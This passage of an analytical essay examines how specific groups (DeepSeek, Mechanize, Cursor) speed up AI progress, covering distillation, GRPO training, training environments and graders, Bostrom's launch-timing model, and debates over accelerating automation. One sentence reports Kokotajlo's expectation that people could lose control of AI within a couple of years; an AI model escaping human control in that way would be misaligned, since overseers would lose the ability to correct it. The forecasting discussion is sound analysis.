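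These cases suggest that ideas that take little compute to develop are more replaceable than ideas that take a lot, because more people can find them. That is reassuring for small groups, which only have enough compute for the first kind. However, skill can also be scarce. FlashAttention needed only a few chips, but writing such code takes considerable engineering effort in a low-level programming language, and few AI researchers have experience with that.

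Publication dates probably make lead times look longer than they are, since a lab may have used a method for months before an outsider published it. The leading labs' methods also don't stay out of reach for long. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year.

A method that somebody else would soon have found gives the field only a temporary lead. Suppose FlashAttention came a year earlier than it would have without Dao and colleagues, and made all training 1.7 times as fast. At twelvefold growth a year, that put labs about two and a half months ahead. By the end of that year, somebody else would have found an equivalent method, so the only lasting gain was whatever people had done with the head start.

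This argument is least reassuring for the transformer. Its 352-fold gain by 2023 was equivalent to more than two years of progress at the same rate, and nobody knows how long the field would have kept improving LSTMs without it. If a small group found a successor whose advantage also grew with scale, that discovery could move the date of transformative AI by far more than any of the minor improvements, and most of the benefit would go to the labs with the most chips.

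## DeepSeek, and whether followers speed up the leaders

In December 2024 and January 2025, DeepSeek released two models that came close to the best American ones. The Chinese company had far fewer chips than the American labs, and it published its trained models along with most of its methods. A *fast follower* is a company that builds much the same kind of model as the frontier labs a few months later. As long as it stays behind, it won't be the first to build transformative AI, but it could still bring it closer by giving the leaders better methods, scaring them into releasing and spending faster, or making them unwilling to slow down.

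DeepSeek may have entered the field because of OpenAI's ChatGPT. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites an unnamed source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. The company had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis, and ChatGPT convinced DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet. If so, ChatGPT's release attracted a capable competitor as well as money.

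### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek-V3, released in December, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. Two of DeepSeek's best-known methods had already been published by then. One is *multi-head latent attention*, which reduces memory use. As a transformer generates text, it keeps a record of every earlier piece, and in a long text these records fill much of the chip's memory. DeepSeek's method compresses them.

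The other is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used it to turn V3 into R1, the reasoning model that it released in January. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each score with the rest of the group:

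   advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

4. An algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT needs an extra model to estimate how well an answer should do. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

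### What the $6 million paid for

DeepSeek said that V3 had cost less than $6 million to train. Its report multiplied the hours of chip time by an assumed rent:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

According to the same report, this leaves out earlier research and the experiments on methods and data. It also leaves out the later reinforcement learning for R1. A rental price doesn't show what it costs to build up a stock of chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND said DeepSeek had reportedly acquired 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States tightened its export controls.

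The missing research costs are probably large. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Still, R1 took little compute to train for what it could do. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a very rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1.

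Many people concluded that China had caught up. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value in one day, the largest one-day loss in the history of the American stock market, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

### How the leaders responded

The leaders could read DeepSeek's papers and download its models, so they could have used its methods. Ho points out that big labs follow the academic literature and that knowledge flows in both directions. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish full accounts of how they train their models, so outsiders can't tell which of DeepSeek's methods they adopted. OpenAI probably learned little from DeepSeek about reasoning, at least. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen had an obvious interest in saying so, but o1 did come out before DeepSeek's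 reasoning model.

Suppose the leaders nevertheless got 10% more out of their compute thanks to DeepSeek. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that gain equals two weeks of progress, and less if the labs would soon have found the same improvements themselves.

A week after R1 came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This was the clearest sign of pressure on a release schedule. OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, at the end of that week. But Altman had announced before R1 appeared that o3-mini would be out in about two weeks, so it can't have come much earlier than planned. Releasing a finished model sooner also does little to speed up the next one, unless the extra revenue or user data helps to train it.

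Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta rose by about two-thirds in 2025, roughly in line with the trend since early 2023, even though the drop in Nvidia's share price might have suggested that spending on data centres would fall. The simpler explanation is that companies mostly carried on with their plans, but DeepSeek might have raised spending through fear of competition and lowered it by about as much through hope of cheaper training.

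The same question arose in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. A follower's release can affect when such models reach the public, but it comes too late to be why the labs started building them.

DeepSeek had a more visible effect on other followers. After R1, several Chinese companies also began to publish their models' parameters. Baidu had been committed to closed models, but it published the parameters of ERNIE 4.5 and, according to Ho, cited DeepSeek as a reason.

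### How a follower gains from a leader

A follower can use distillation, training its own model on a leader's outputs. Distillation has become more valuable as labs have shifted toward reinforcement learning, in which a model may try a problem many times before it finds a good solution. A follower can train on the solution without repeating the failed attempts. American firms now spend more than half their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

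DeepSeek showed how well distillation works by training smaller models on 800,000 examples from R1. One small model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test. But a small model can learn only a limited amount this way. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

Distillation also works less well for agents. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that an imitator trains on situations its teacher encountered, but its own mistakes lead it into situations it has no examples of. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps has only a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without one. After a mistake, it needs to know how to recover, which the teacher's examples may not show. Ho therefore expects followers to also need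 their own reinforcement learning.

Many developers distil their own models or have permission to use someone else's. Anthropic objects to companies that distil without permission, and says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on the technique. Anthropic estimates that its new defences have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. The defences might also cost it about 5 to 7% of its revenue. If so, the followers copying Anthropic's models had also been helping to pay for its research.

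A follower also saves money by knowing what works. OpenAI had to discover that training on long written reasoning was worth the expense, whereas DeepSeek could see the result in o1 before releasing R1. Similarly, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a rival to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, within seven months of DeepMind presenting its model, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but few of the details. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on one measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and by Ho's rough estimate took about half the compute to train.

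Frontier labs also pay a premium for new datasets and training environments, which suppliers often sell more widely for much less a few months later. The newsletter ChinaTalk calls all these advantages of following "drafting", after the way cyclists ride behind one another to avoid the wind.

### How far behind followers are

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 on Epoch's index and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6. At 15 points a year, that gap equals about six months. Early in 2025, Heim forecast in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that China would probably match American models by the end of the year.

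These figures are based on public releases. ChinaTalk's author adds about two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally before releasing them, while Chinese labs seem to release theirs quickly. The lag may also be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the gap could reach nine months as the United States restricts the rental of chips abroad and labs make distillation harder.

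How much a follower appears to lag also depends on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues show that on any test with a maximum score, a cheap model's score will eventually converge with an expensive one's, since both approach the maximum. On a measure without a ceiling, such as how long a task a model can complete, the leader may stay ahead forever. A programmer who checks an agent's work every few hours might stop noticing the difference, while one who wants it to work alone for months would still notice it.

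The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated how much of China's progress comes from distillation. As ChinaTalk describes the calculation, the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. That alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. Based partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, the Institute estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. 80,000 Hours describes this as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

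These numbers fit a simple rule:

lead in months = 13 × log(ratio of compute) / log(16)

Each doubling of the ratio then corresponds to about 3.25 months. The rule implies that effective compute grows about thirteenfold a year, which is close to other estimates for chips and methods combined. Growth in chips alone, at fourfold a year, would take two years to close a sixteenfold gap. So the 13-month figure seems to hold only if followers already have methods as good as the leaders'. Followers who had to invent those methods themselves would be further behind.

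The result also depends heavily on the compute ratio. Ho reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The AI Futures Project had earlier put total US compute at about five times China's. The table applies the rule to each ratio and shows how many months distillation and other borrowing would have to explain.

| Compute ratio | Lag expected from compute alone | Months left to explain if the real lag is 7 months | If it is 9 months |
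|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 months | 0.5 | None |
| 10 | 10.8 months | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 13 months | 6 | 4 |

At a ratio of five, a chip shortage explains the whole lag, and distillation seems to contribute almost nothing. The national ratio is probably the wrong one to use, because what matters is how much compute a single project can use. But even at a ratio of 16, the 6.5-month figure fits the observed lag only if Chinese labs gained little from anything else.

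There is little direct evidence on how much distillation improves training efficiency. Ho found that the compute savings for R1's distilled models ranged from several-fold on GPQA to a hundredfold or more on a mathematics test. Olmo 3, an open model trained with distillation and other methods, beat comparable models while using a sixth as much training text. Ho concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can make training several times more efficient across a broad range of tasks. The Institute's fourfold estimate is therefore plausible, but it would be hard to rule out a factor of two or eight.

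### Do groups with less compute invent more?

Ho argues that we shouldn't expect groups with less compute to find new methods faster. Most of what AI labs spend on compute goes to experiments, and richer labs can run more of them. They can also hire better people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the transformer all came from Google or OpenAI. If Ho is right, a shortage of chips probably didn't make DeepSeek more inventive, and followers like it are unlikely to supply the leaders with a stream of efficient methods.

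DeepSeek's attention method and GRPO are evidence against this, and Ho acknowledges both. He also grants that a lab short of chips has more reason to try a risky idea that could save a lot of compute, whereas a lab planning an enormous training run may prefer methods it trusts. Some famous inventions, such as the first transformers, also didn't need a rich lab's budget. These cases show that poorer groups can make important discoveries, but Ho would be wrong only if poorer groups made more of them than rich labs do. ChinaTalk judges that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones.

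### What happens if the leaders slow down

If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would slow down too, because followers get part of their speed from the leaders. Many people assume instead that Chinese labs would keep going at the same speed and overtake them. If the leaders stopped improving their models today, followers could go on distilling the existing models until they had nearly caught up, but would then have to rely on their own compute and methods. If the Institute's figures are right, followers are 13 months behind on that basis, so they would need about 13 months to pass the leaders, not seven. It would take longer still if their methods improved more slowly without American ideas to copy.

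scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, makes a related distinction. Published lags usually look backward and measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. A slowdown depends on the forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. That is harder to estimate because it depends on future chips and talent.

ChinaTalk considers two milder policies. In the first, American labs would keep building but wait another six months to release each model. Followers would then wait six months longer for models to copy, and the true lead might grow, but this would not delay transformative AI in the labs. The second policy, limiting the labs' compute, would slow them down but shrink their lead less than one might expect. By the rule above, American labs that gave up half their compute would lose about three months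 of their lead.

Losing access to American models would slow some followers more than others. Interconnected, a blog, argues that independent Chinese labs distil because they lack good data, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from the parent company's other businesses. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has reportedly banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying Claude could help it catch up but would hardly let it get ahead. If American labs cut off access, more followers may invest in their own reinforcement learning and become harder to slow down later.

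### The date, or who has the technology

If transformative AI counts as having arrived once the first lab has it, the direct effect of a follower like DeepSeek is mostly on who has the technology a few months later. Its methods might save the leaders days or weeks, and neither R1 nor Kimi K3 visibly changed the leaders' research or spending. If the date instead depends on when the rest of the economy puts such AI to work, cheap models that anyone can download could bring it forward. In August 2026, seven of the ten models that developers used most on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese open-weight models, according to a Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

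A follower's largest effect on the leaders may be political. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China. If he is right, and distillation has cut that lead from 13 months to 6.5, then American labs have lost 6.5 months of safe delay, far more time than DeepSeek's methods could have saved them.

This matters only if the labs would otherwise have used the time. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would feel large enough, because people in Washington keep finding new reasons to think China is catching up. If followers slow down when the leaders do, the United States could delay by more than its measured lead without falling behind, so Amodei's limit is too strict. An American or European company that trained an equally good model a few months late would put the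 leaders under commercial pressure, but it would give Washington much less reason to reject a slowdown than a Chinese company would.

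## Mechanize, and the sale of training environments to frontier labs

Mechanize, a San Francisco company with about 35 staff in mid-2026, makes practice tasks for AI models and sells them to frontier labs. It trains no large model of its own, but labs use the tasks to train their next models. A supplier like this can therefore contribute to those models more directly than a firm that only pays to use the current ones. Mechanize's founders want transformative AI to come sooner and have publicly defended that view.

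### How a training environment works

A *training environment* is a simulated task with automatic scoring, in which a model learns by trial and error. Mechanize keeps its commercial tasks confidential, but Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu (2026) published a similar one in *Introducing GBA Eval*. The model has to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, an old handheld games console, so that the console's games can run on an ordinary computer. It works in a simulated workspace where it can write files, run its program and fix errors.

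A program called a *grader* then scores the result without anyone having to look at it. The console has no clock or other source of randomness, so the same button presses at the same moments always produce the same game. Mechanize's engineers recorded sequences of button presses, such as those that get through a game's first levels. The grader feeds each recording to the model's emulator and to a trusted one, and compares their pictures frame by frame.

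Suppose a lab trained a model on this task with GRPO, DeepSeek's method of comparing each attempt with the rest of its group. Four attempts match the trusted emulator on 20%, 20%, 40% and 80% of frames. The average is 40% and the standard deviation is about 24 points, so the attempts get advantages of about −0.8, −0.8, 0 and 1.6. The algorithm makes the choices in the best attempt more likely and those in the two worst less likely. Over many rounds and many tasks, the model may pick up habits that help with software in general, such as testing each part before building the next.

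If all four attempts had scored 0%, or all 100%, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. A task is therefore useful only while models' scores vary between attempts, so labs need a steady supply of harder tasks as models improve. In its guide for job applicants, Mechanize suggests taking a first idea for a task and making it ten times harder.

One engineer spends about a week on each task, mostly on making the grader fair. In one failure the guide describes, a prompt told the model to submit its work to the project's main branch, but the model made its own copy of the project and submitted the work there. The grader checked only the original and gave a score of zero. In training, that score would have discouraged the model from doing whatever it had done well.

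Bad tasks also waste a lot of computation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that a model learns from every piece of text in initial training, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands or even millions of pieces before it gets a score. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) says a lab can pay for a small number of carefully made tasks or generate many cheap ones that are less varied and teach less. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu favour carefully made tasks, which their company sells.

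### The company and its deal with Google

Mechanize's three founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, came from Epoch AI. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who catalogued the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.) On 17 April 2025 they said they would make the environments, tests and data needed for "the full automation of the economy", and wanted to achieve it as soon as possible (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They put the potential market at the world's total wages, around $60 trillion a year.

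Their backers included former GitHub head Nat Friedman, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The copy of the announcement in thezvi's *You Better Mechanize* also lists Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, but the version on the company's website omits him.

Mechanize started with software because a program can grade code. It says it sells to the leading AI labs but does not name them. In August 2026, Google was in talks to hire some of its staff and license its technology for more than $1.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. The licence would not be exclusive, so Mechanize could keep selling to Google's rivals. By September, Google had completed a deal, and Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had reportedly joined Google DeepMind, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*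 (2026). By November, Erdil also worked at Google DeepMind. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive, Guive Assadi.

### The size of the market

The available figures are for individual companies. Earlier in 2026, Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. A competitor, Plato, raised $16 million in October to build simulated workplaces for agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Mercor, which supplies labs with experts to write and check training data, bought the environment maker Deeptune in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

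These sums reflect what investors hope to earn, which may be far from what labs now spend. Anthropic's compute bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, if a quarter of the bill went to reinforcement learning, and Anthropic spent a tenth as much on tasks as on the compute to train on them, its tasks would cost about $1 billion a year. Both fractions are guesses, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

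### What a lab would lose if one supplier withdrew

Training environments as a whole probably matter a great deal. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, attribute most of the recent gains in software agents to reinforcement learning, and write that a shortage of tasks with working environments and reliable tests limits this training. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* is sceptical of the view, held by some people, that labs have so far trained on poor environments and that progress will jump once they get good ones. If labs have been improving their environments all along, further improvements may only keep progress on its present trend.

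A single supplier matters much less, because a lab that lost one could buy from others or generate tasks automatically. Badertdinov and colleagues built a system that collects tasks from real software projects, and *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for producing software environments at scale. Mechanize says that careful checking sets its tasks apart from public ones collected in this way, but it also uses AI for part of its work. A lab could also hire engineers to make tasks. The skills don't seem very rare, since Mechanize has advertised for programmers with no more than two years' experience and no background in AI.

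Google's offer is evidence that good suppliers are hard to replace quickly. It offered more than $1.5 billion for a company of 35 people, or over $40 million per person, though the sum also covers the licence and perhaps payments to investors. Google was in a hurry because its models had fallen behind in coding, so it may have paid for speed more than for anything it could not eventually have built itself.

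By a rough calculation, a supplier that makes 5% of the useful tasks adds about three days of progress a year. This assumes that reinforcement learning accounts for the whole speed-up since 2024 on Epoch AI's index, in which case it produces nearly half of current progress. It also assumes that a third of that half comes from the tasks and the rest from compute and methods. If the lab could replace four fifths of the supplier's contribution, the figure would fall to little more than half a day. A supplier that made 20% of the useful tasks and had no substitute would add about eleven days.

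Apart from the index scores, these inputs are guesses. The result could be too low, particularly for software tasks, because a model that programs better can speed up a lab's own research. A supplier may also help a lab by finding where its model fails. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that lab researchers describe a lack of good tests as a major bottleneck.

The deal with Google probably changed the arrival date of transformative AI by less than its price might suggest. Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding, so the engineers' work there will mainly affect which companies have the technology, unless Google's progress pushes the leaders to go faster.

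### The founders' case for going faster

Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. It argues that physical limits and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop and in what order, and that attempts to block one only delay it. The near-simultaneous discoveries in the history of training methods are consistent with this. If a firm builds only tools that assist workers, the enormous savings from replacing those workers still give others a reason to build agents that do the whole job.

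Even if this is true, it does not justify hurrying. The argument for holding back is about when transformative AI arrives, and the founders concede in their essay that barriers can delay a technology. Their wish to automate work as soon as possible also makes sense only if Mechanize can affect the timing. If it can't, it neither does harm by speeding AI up nor brings the benefits sooner. So the founders also need to show that delay is bad.

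They gave further reasons in an interview with Patel in April 2025, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, reviewed at length:

- *Full automation is far off.* They did not expect AI that could do everything a remote worker does until 2040–2045. The compute behind leading models had grown about ten-billion-fold in ten years, but might grow only another thousandfold before reaching its limits. Breakthroughs that had come every three years or so would then take longer.
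- *Automation will make people richer.* They thought the economy could grow by 30% a year. Wages would rise at first and eventually fall, but by then people could live on the capital they owned.
- *Delay costs lives.* People die every year whom better medicine could save. The founders gave more weight to people alive today than to future generations, partly because nobody can reliably predict the long-term effects of present choices.
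- *Powerful AI need not be hostile.* Erdil saw no evidence that AI would become misaligned just because it became superintelligent. AIs that already ran most of the economy would also gain little by seizing the rest.

The founders were nevertheless unsure whether speeding up AI made a good outcome more or less likely, so their case relies heavily on the benefits to people alive today.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

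In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out how much risk those benefits could justify. He compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. His model takes a *person-affecting* view, counting only the interests of people who already exist.

Bostrom first considers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

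(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. More generally, launching is worthwhile when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. The threshold depends heavily on what medicine achieves. If a successful launch only extends remaining life from 40 years to 60, the acceptable risk falls to 33%, or 67% if life also becomes twice as good.

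Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research gradually reduces the risk. Waiting saves lives by making the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. In simplified form, another year's wait is worthwhile as long as

fall in risk during the year > share of people who die that year × chance of a successful launch

Suppose the risk starts at 30% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by 3 percentage points. At a death rate of 2.5% a year (a life expectancy of 40 years), the chance of dying before the launch offsets 1.75 points of that gain (2.5% × 70%). After about four years the risk is down to 20%, and another year would gain 2 points and lose 2, so it is time to launch.

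Bostrom finds that the best delay before launch is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. A short wait is enough if research reduces the risk very quickly, and waiting gains little if research barely reduces it. The better life would be after launch, the less attractive waiting becomes. People who care less about the distant future have more reason to wait, unless life after launch would be so much better that they want it to start soon. Bostrom concludes that under many of the assumptions he considers, it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

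Assuming a constant death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. Bostrom puts current deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The rate is this low because most people alive are still fairly young. At that rate, waiting in the example above remains worthwhile until the risk falls to about 7%, which takes well over ten years.

The model also applies to a supplier that brings the date forward by three days. If a successful launch ended death from disease and ageing at once, those three days would save up to half a million lives. But if the risk that everyone dies is 20% and falls by 2 percentage points a year, losing three days of safety research raises it by 0.016 points, which is equivalent to about 1.3 million deaths. If the risk is 5% and falls by half a point a year, the lives saved outweigh the added risk. A three-day shift therefore matters,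 but whether it does good or harm depends on the size of the risk and how fast safety research reduces it.

Bostrom's paper only partly supports the founders. The plan it favours includes a pause before deployment, and a company that sells tasks to labs can't make them pause. The result could also reverse if future generations count. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that, on that view, even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

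### The objections to Mechanize

Some critics objected to the goal itself, however long it takes to reach. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, thought that automating most labour would be a huge loss for most people and would contribute to runaway AI progress. Jan Kulveit, a safety researcher, argued that the founders had no solution to *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence as AI takes over the work that made institutions depend on them. The founders answer that people will own capital, but Mowshowitz doubts that people with no other source of power could keep it for long.

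Aguirre also noted that many of the world's largest companies were already trying to automate labour because the potential reward is so large. This makes Mechanize's aims look more harmful but its effects less important, since others would pursue the same goal without it.

Critics also disagreed about whether Mechanize was advancing general AI or only applying it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, at first welcomed the company because he wanted to see more specialised AI instead of general superintelligence. Ngo replied that this was one of the least specialised AI products he had heard a company pitch. It was meant to teach agents to finish long tasks without clear criteria for success, coordinate with others and change plans when something went wrong. He expected this kind of autonomy to be the slowest part of AGI to arrive, so he thought advancing it would matter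 more than improving something AI already did well. Kulveit added that such skills make a model's raw reasoning more valuable, which gives labs more reason to race to improve it.

The critics seem right about the announcement on this point, but Mechanize has so far concentrated on software, a narrower focus than the plan Ngo described. This focus is unlikely to reassure people who worry about AI research in particular, since most of that research involves writing software.

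Ngo also complained that the founders had gained a reputation partly through work with the AI safety community, then used it to speed up AI. Besiroglu replied that they had never belonged to that community. Tao Lin, another acquaintance, supported him, saying that the three founders had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to speeding up AI.

Kulveit later criticised the founders' claim that the future is already written. He accepted that humanity is not very coordinated today, but thought it was becoming more capable of acting deliberately, and that a civilisation able to do so could choose which technologies to develop. Drago likewise argued in *Technocalvinism* that society can develop some technologies before others. Changing only the order or date of development may be enough if safety researchers can make good use of an extra year, so neither has to show that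 a technology can be stopped forever.

Mowshowitz thought the argument depended mostly on how soon superintelligence would arrive. If it was decades away, he wrote, speeding up practical automation could make sense, because people would benefit for a long time before it arrived. If it was near, the same work would shorten the time left to prepare. He no longer worried that such companies would draw more money into AI, and cared more about which capabilities they advanced.

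### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

Patel, the podcaster who had invested in Mechanize, brought Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo together in November 2026 to discuss these dates. They disagreed mainly about the likelihood of a *software-only singularity*, in which AIs improve AI research without needing many more chips or much new data from outside, and each improvement helps them make the next. Ten years of progress might then take about six months. Erdil put the chance of this happening within three years at 10 to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

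Kokotajlo expected labs to fully automate AI research, probably in 2027. He expected progress to accelerate after that, and current weaknesses, such as the large amount of data AIs need to learn, to disappear fairly quickly. He also thought people would probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially. Erdil thought the evidence for such a feedback loop was too weak to make it likely, and that it was too early to pause.

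The two views also imply different futures for suppliers. If AI can soon make and grade its own practice tasks, companies like Mechanize will matter only until then, and what they sell now may help labs reach that point. If Erdil is right that progress will keep depending on outside data, suppliers could stay important for years, but the three days that one of them adds each year would be a small part of the time remaining.

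Erdil's short-term expectations have changed much more than his long-term ones. In April 2025 he and Besiroglu said AI was very far from being able to pick up a newly released game on Steam, an online games shop, and play it. By November 2026 he expected that in 2027 AI would beat any game on Steam and robots would be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Yet his median date for full automation, 2040, was at the early end of the range he and Besiroglu had given for a complete remote worker. He may have been right that such milestones are weak evidence about the hardest parts of human work, but progress on one of them was faster than he expected, which is a reason to take earlier dates more seriously.

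Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not very far apart. Both thought the world needed a plan for superintelligence even if Erdil's lower estimate was right, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if the plan might require a treaty.

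## Cursor, and what ordinary customers contribute

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Michael Truell and three fellow MIT students founded the company behind it in 2022 and released the editor in March 2023. Much like the makers of the software agent, they started with no large model of their own and paid frontier labs each time a user asked for help. Three years later, Cursor was training models that came close to the best ones for programming, and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also trains the Grok models, agreed to buy it for $60 billion.

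### What Cursor paid the labs

Semafor's *SpaceX wins big with Cursor* describes how users paid Cursor a monthly subscription and Cursor paid the labs for the computing that users' requests took. In August 2025 the newsletter Newcomer reported, citing unnamed sources, that Cursor spent more on serving its users than they paid. The largest losses came from individual developers who used the agent heavily on subscription plans.

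TechTrenches' *The $50 Billion Utility* (2026) puts Cursor's payments to Anthropic in mid-2025 at $650 million a year, on revenue of $500 million. It also cites a calculation by Foundamental, a venture-capital firm, that Cursor was losing 30 cents on each dollar of revenue. A loss at that rate on $500 million in revenue implies costs of exactly $650 million, so the $650 million figure may be Cursor's total cost of serving its users, of which Anthropic's bill was only a part.

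According to an unnamed employee cited in 鲍's *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese account of Cursor's rise, Cursor early on supplied 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. The share must have been lower by mid-2025, when Anthropic's revenue was about $2.3 billion a year. Even $650 million from Cursor would have been only 28% of that.

Little of this money was left for research. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.02 billion serving customers who paid it $1.16 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That left 12 cents of each dollar. If Cursor was a typical customer and really paid $650 million, Anthropic kept about $78 million, or 3% of what it was spending on compute for training, research and its own use. Cursor may have helped Anthropic more by showing investors that programmers would pay for its models.

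### From applying capabilities to advancing them

Cursor's first model, Tab, suggested code as the programmer typed. In late 2025 the company released Composer, a model for its agent, explaining that developers wanted a model fast enough to keep them in the flow of their work. Cursor also had a commercial reason. Anthropic had launched a competing agent, Claude Code, after privately assuring Cursor's managers, according to 鲍, that it was mainly a research project. In January 2026 Truell called an urgent staff meeting and told employees that Cursor had to build its own models. By February Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year, about half a billion more than Cursor.

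In March it released Composer 2. Cursor's research team describes the training in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026):

1. *Choose a base.* The team started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.
2. *Continue the initial training.* The model learned to predict more text, most of it code.
3. *Train by trial and error.* The model made several attempts at each of a large set of programming tasks, in simulated copies of the Cursor editor. An algorithm similar to DeepSeek's GRPO then made the choices in the better attempts more likely.

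The team made two changes to GRPO. It removed an adjustment for the length of each attempt, because the adjustment introduces a length bias. It also stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If all the attempts are about equally good, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns trivial differences into large ones.

Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 44.2 for its predecessor, 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Composer 2 cost a tenth as much per token as Opus 4.6. Cursor did not mention at launch that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi, and a co-founder apologised after Moonshot's employees discovered this.

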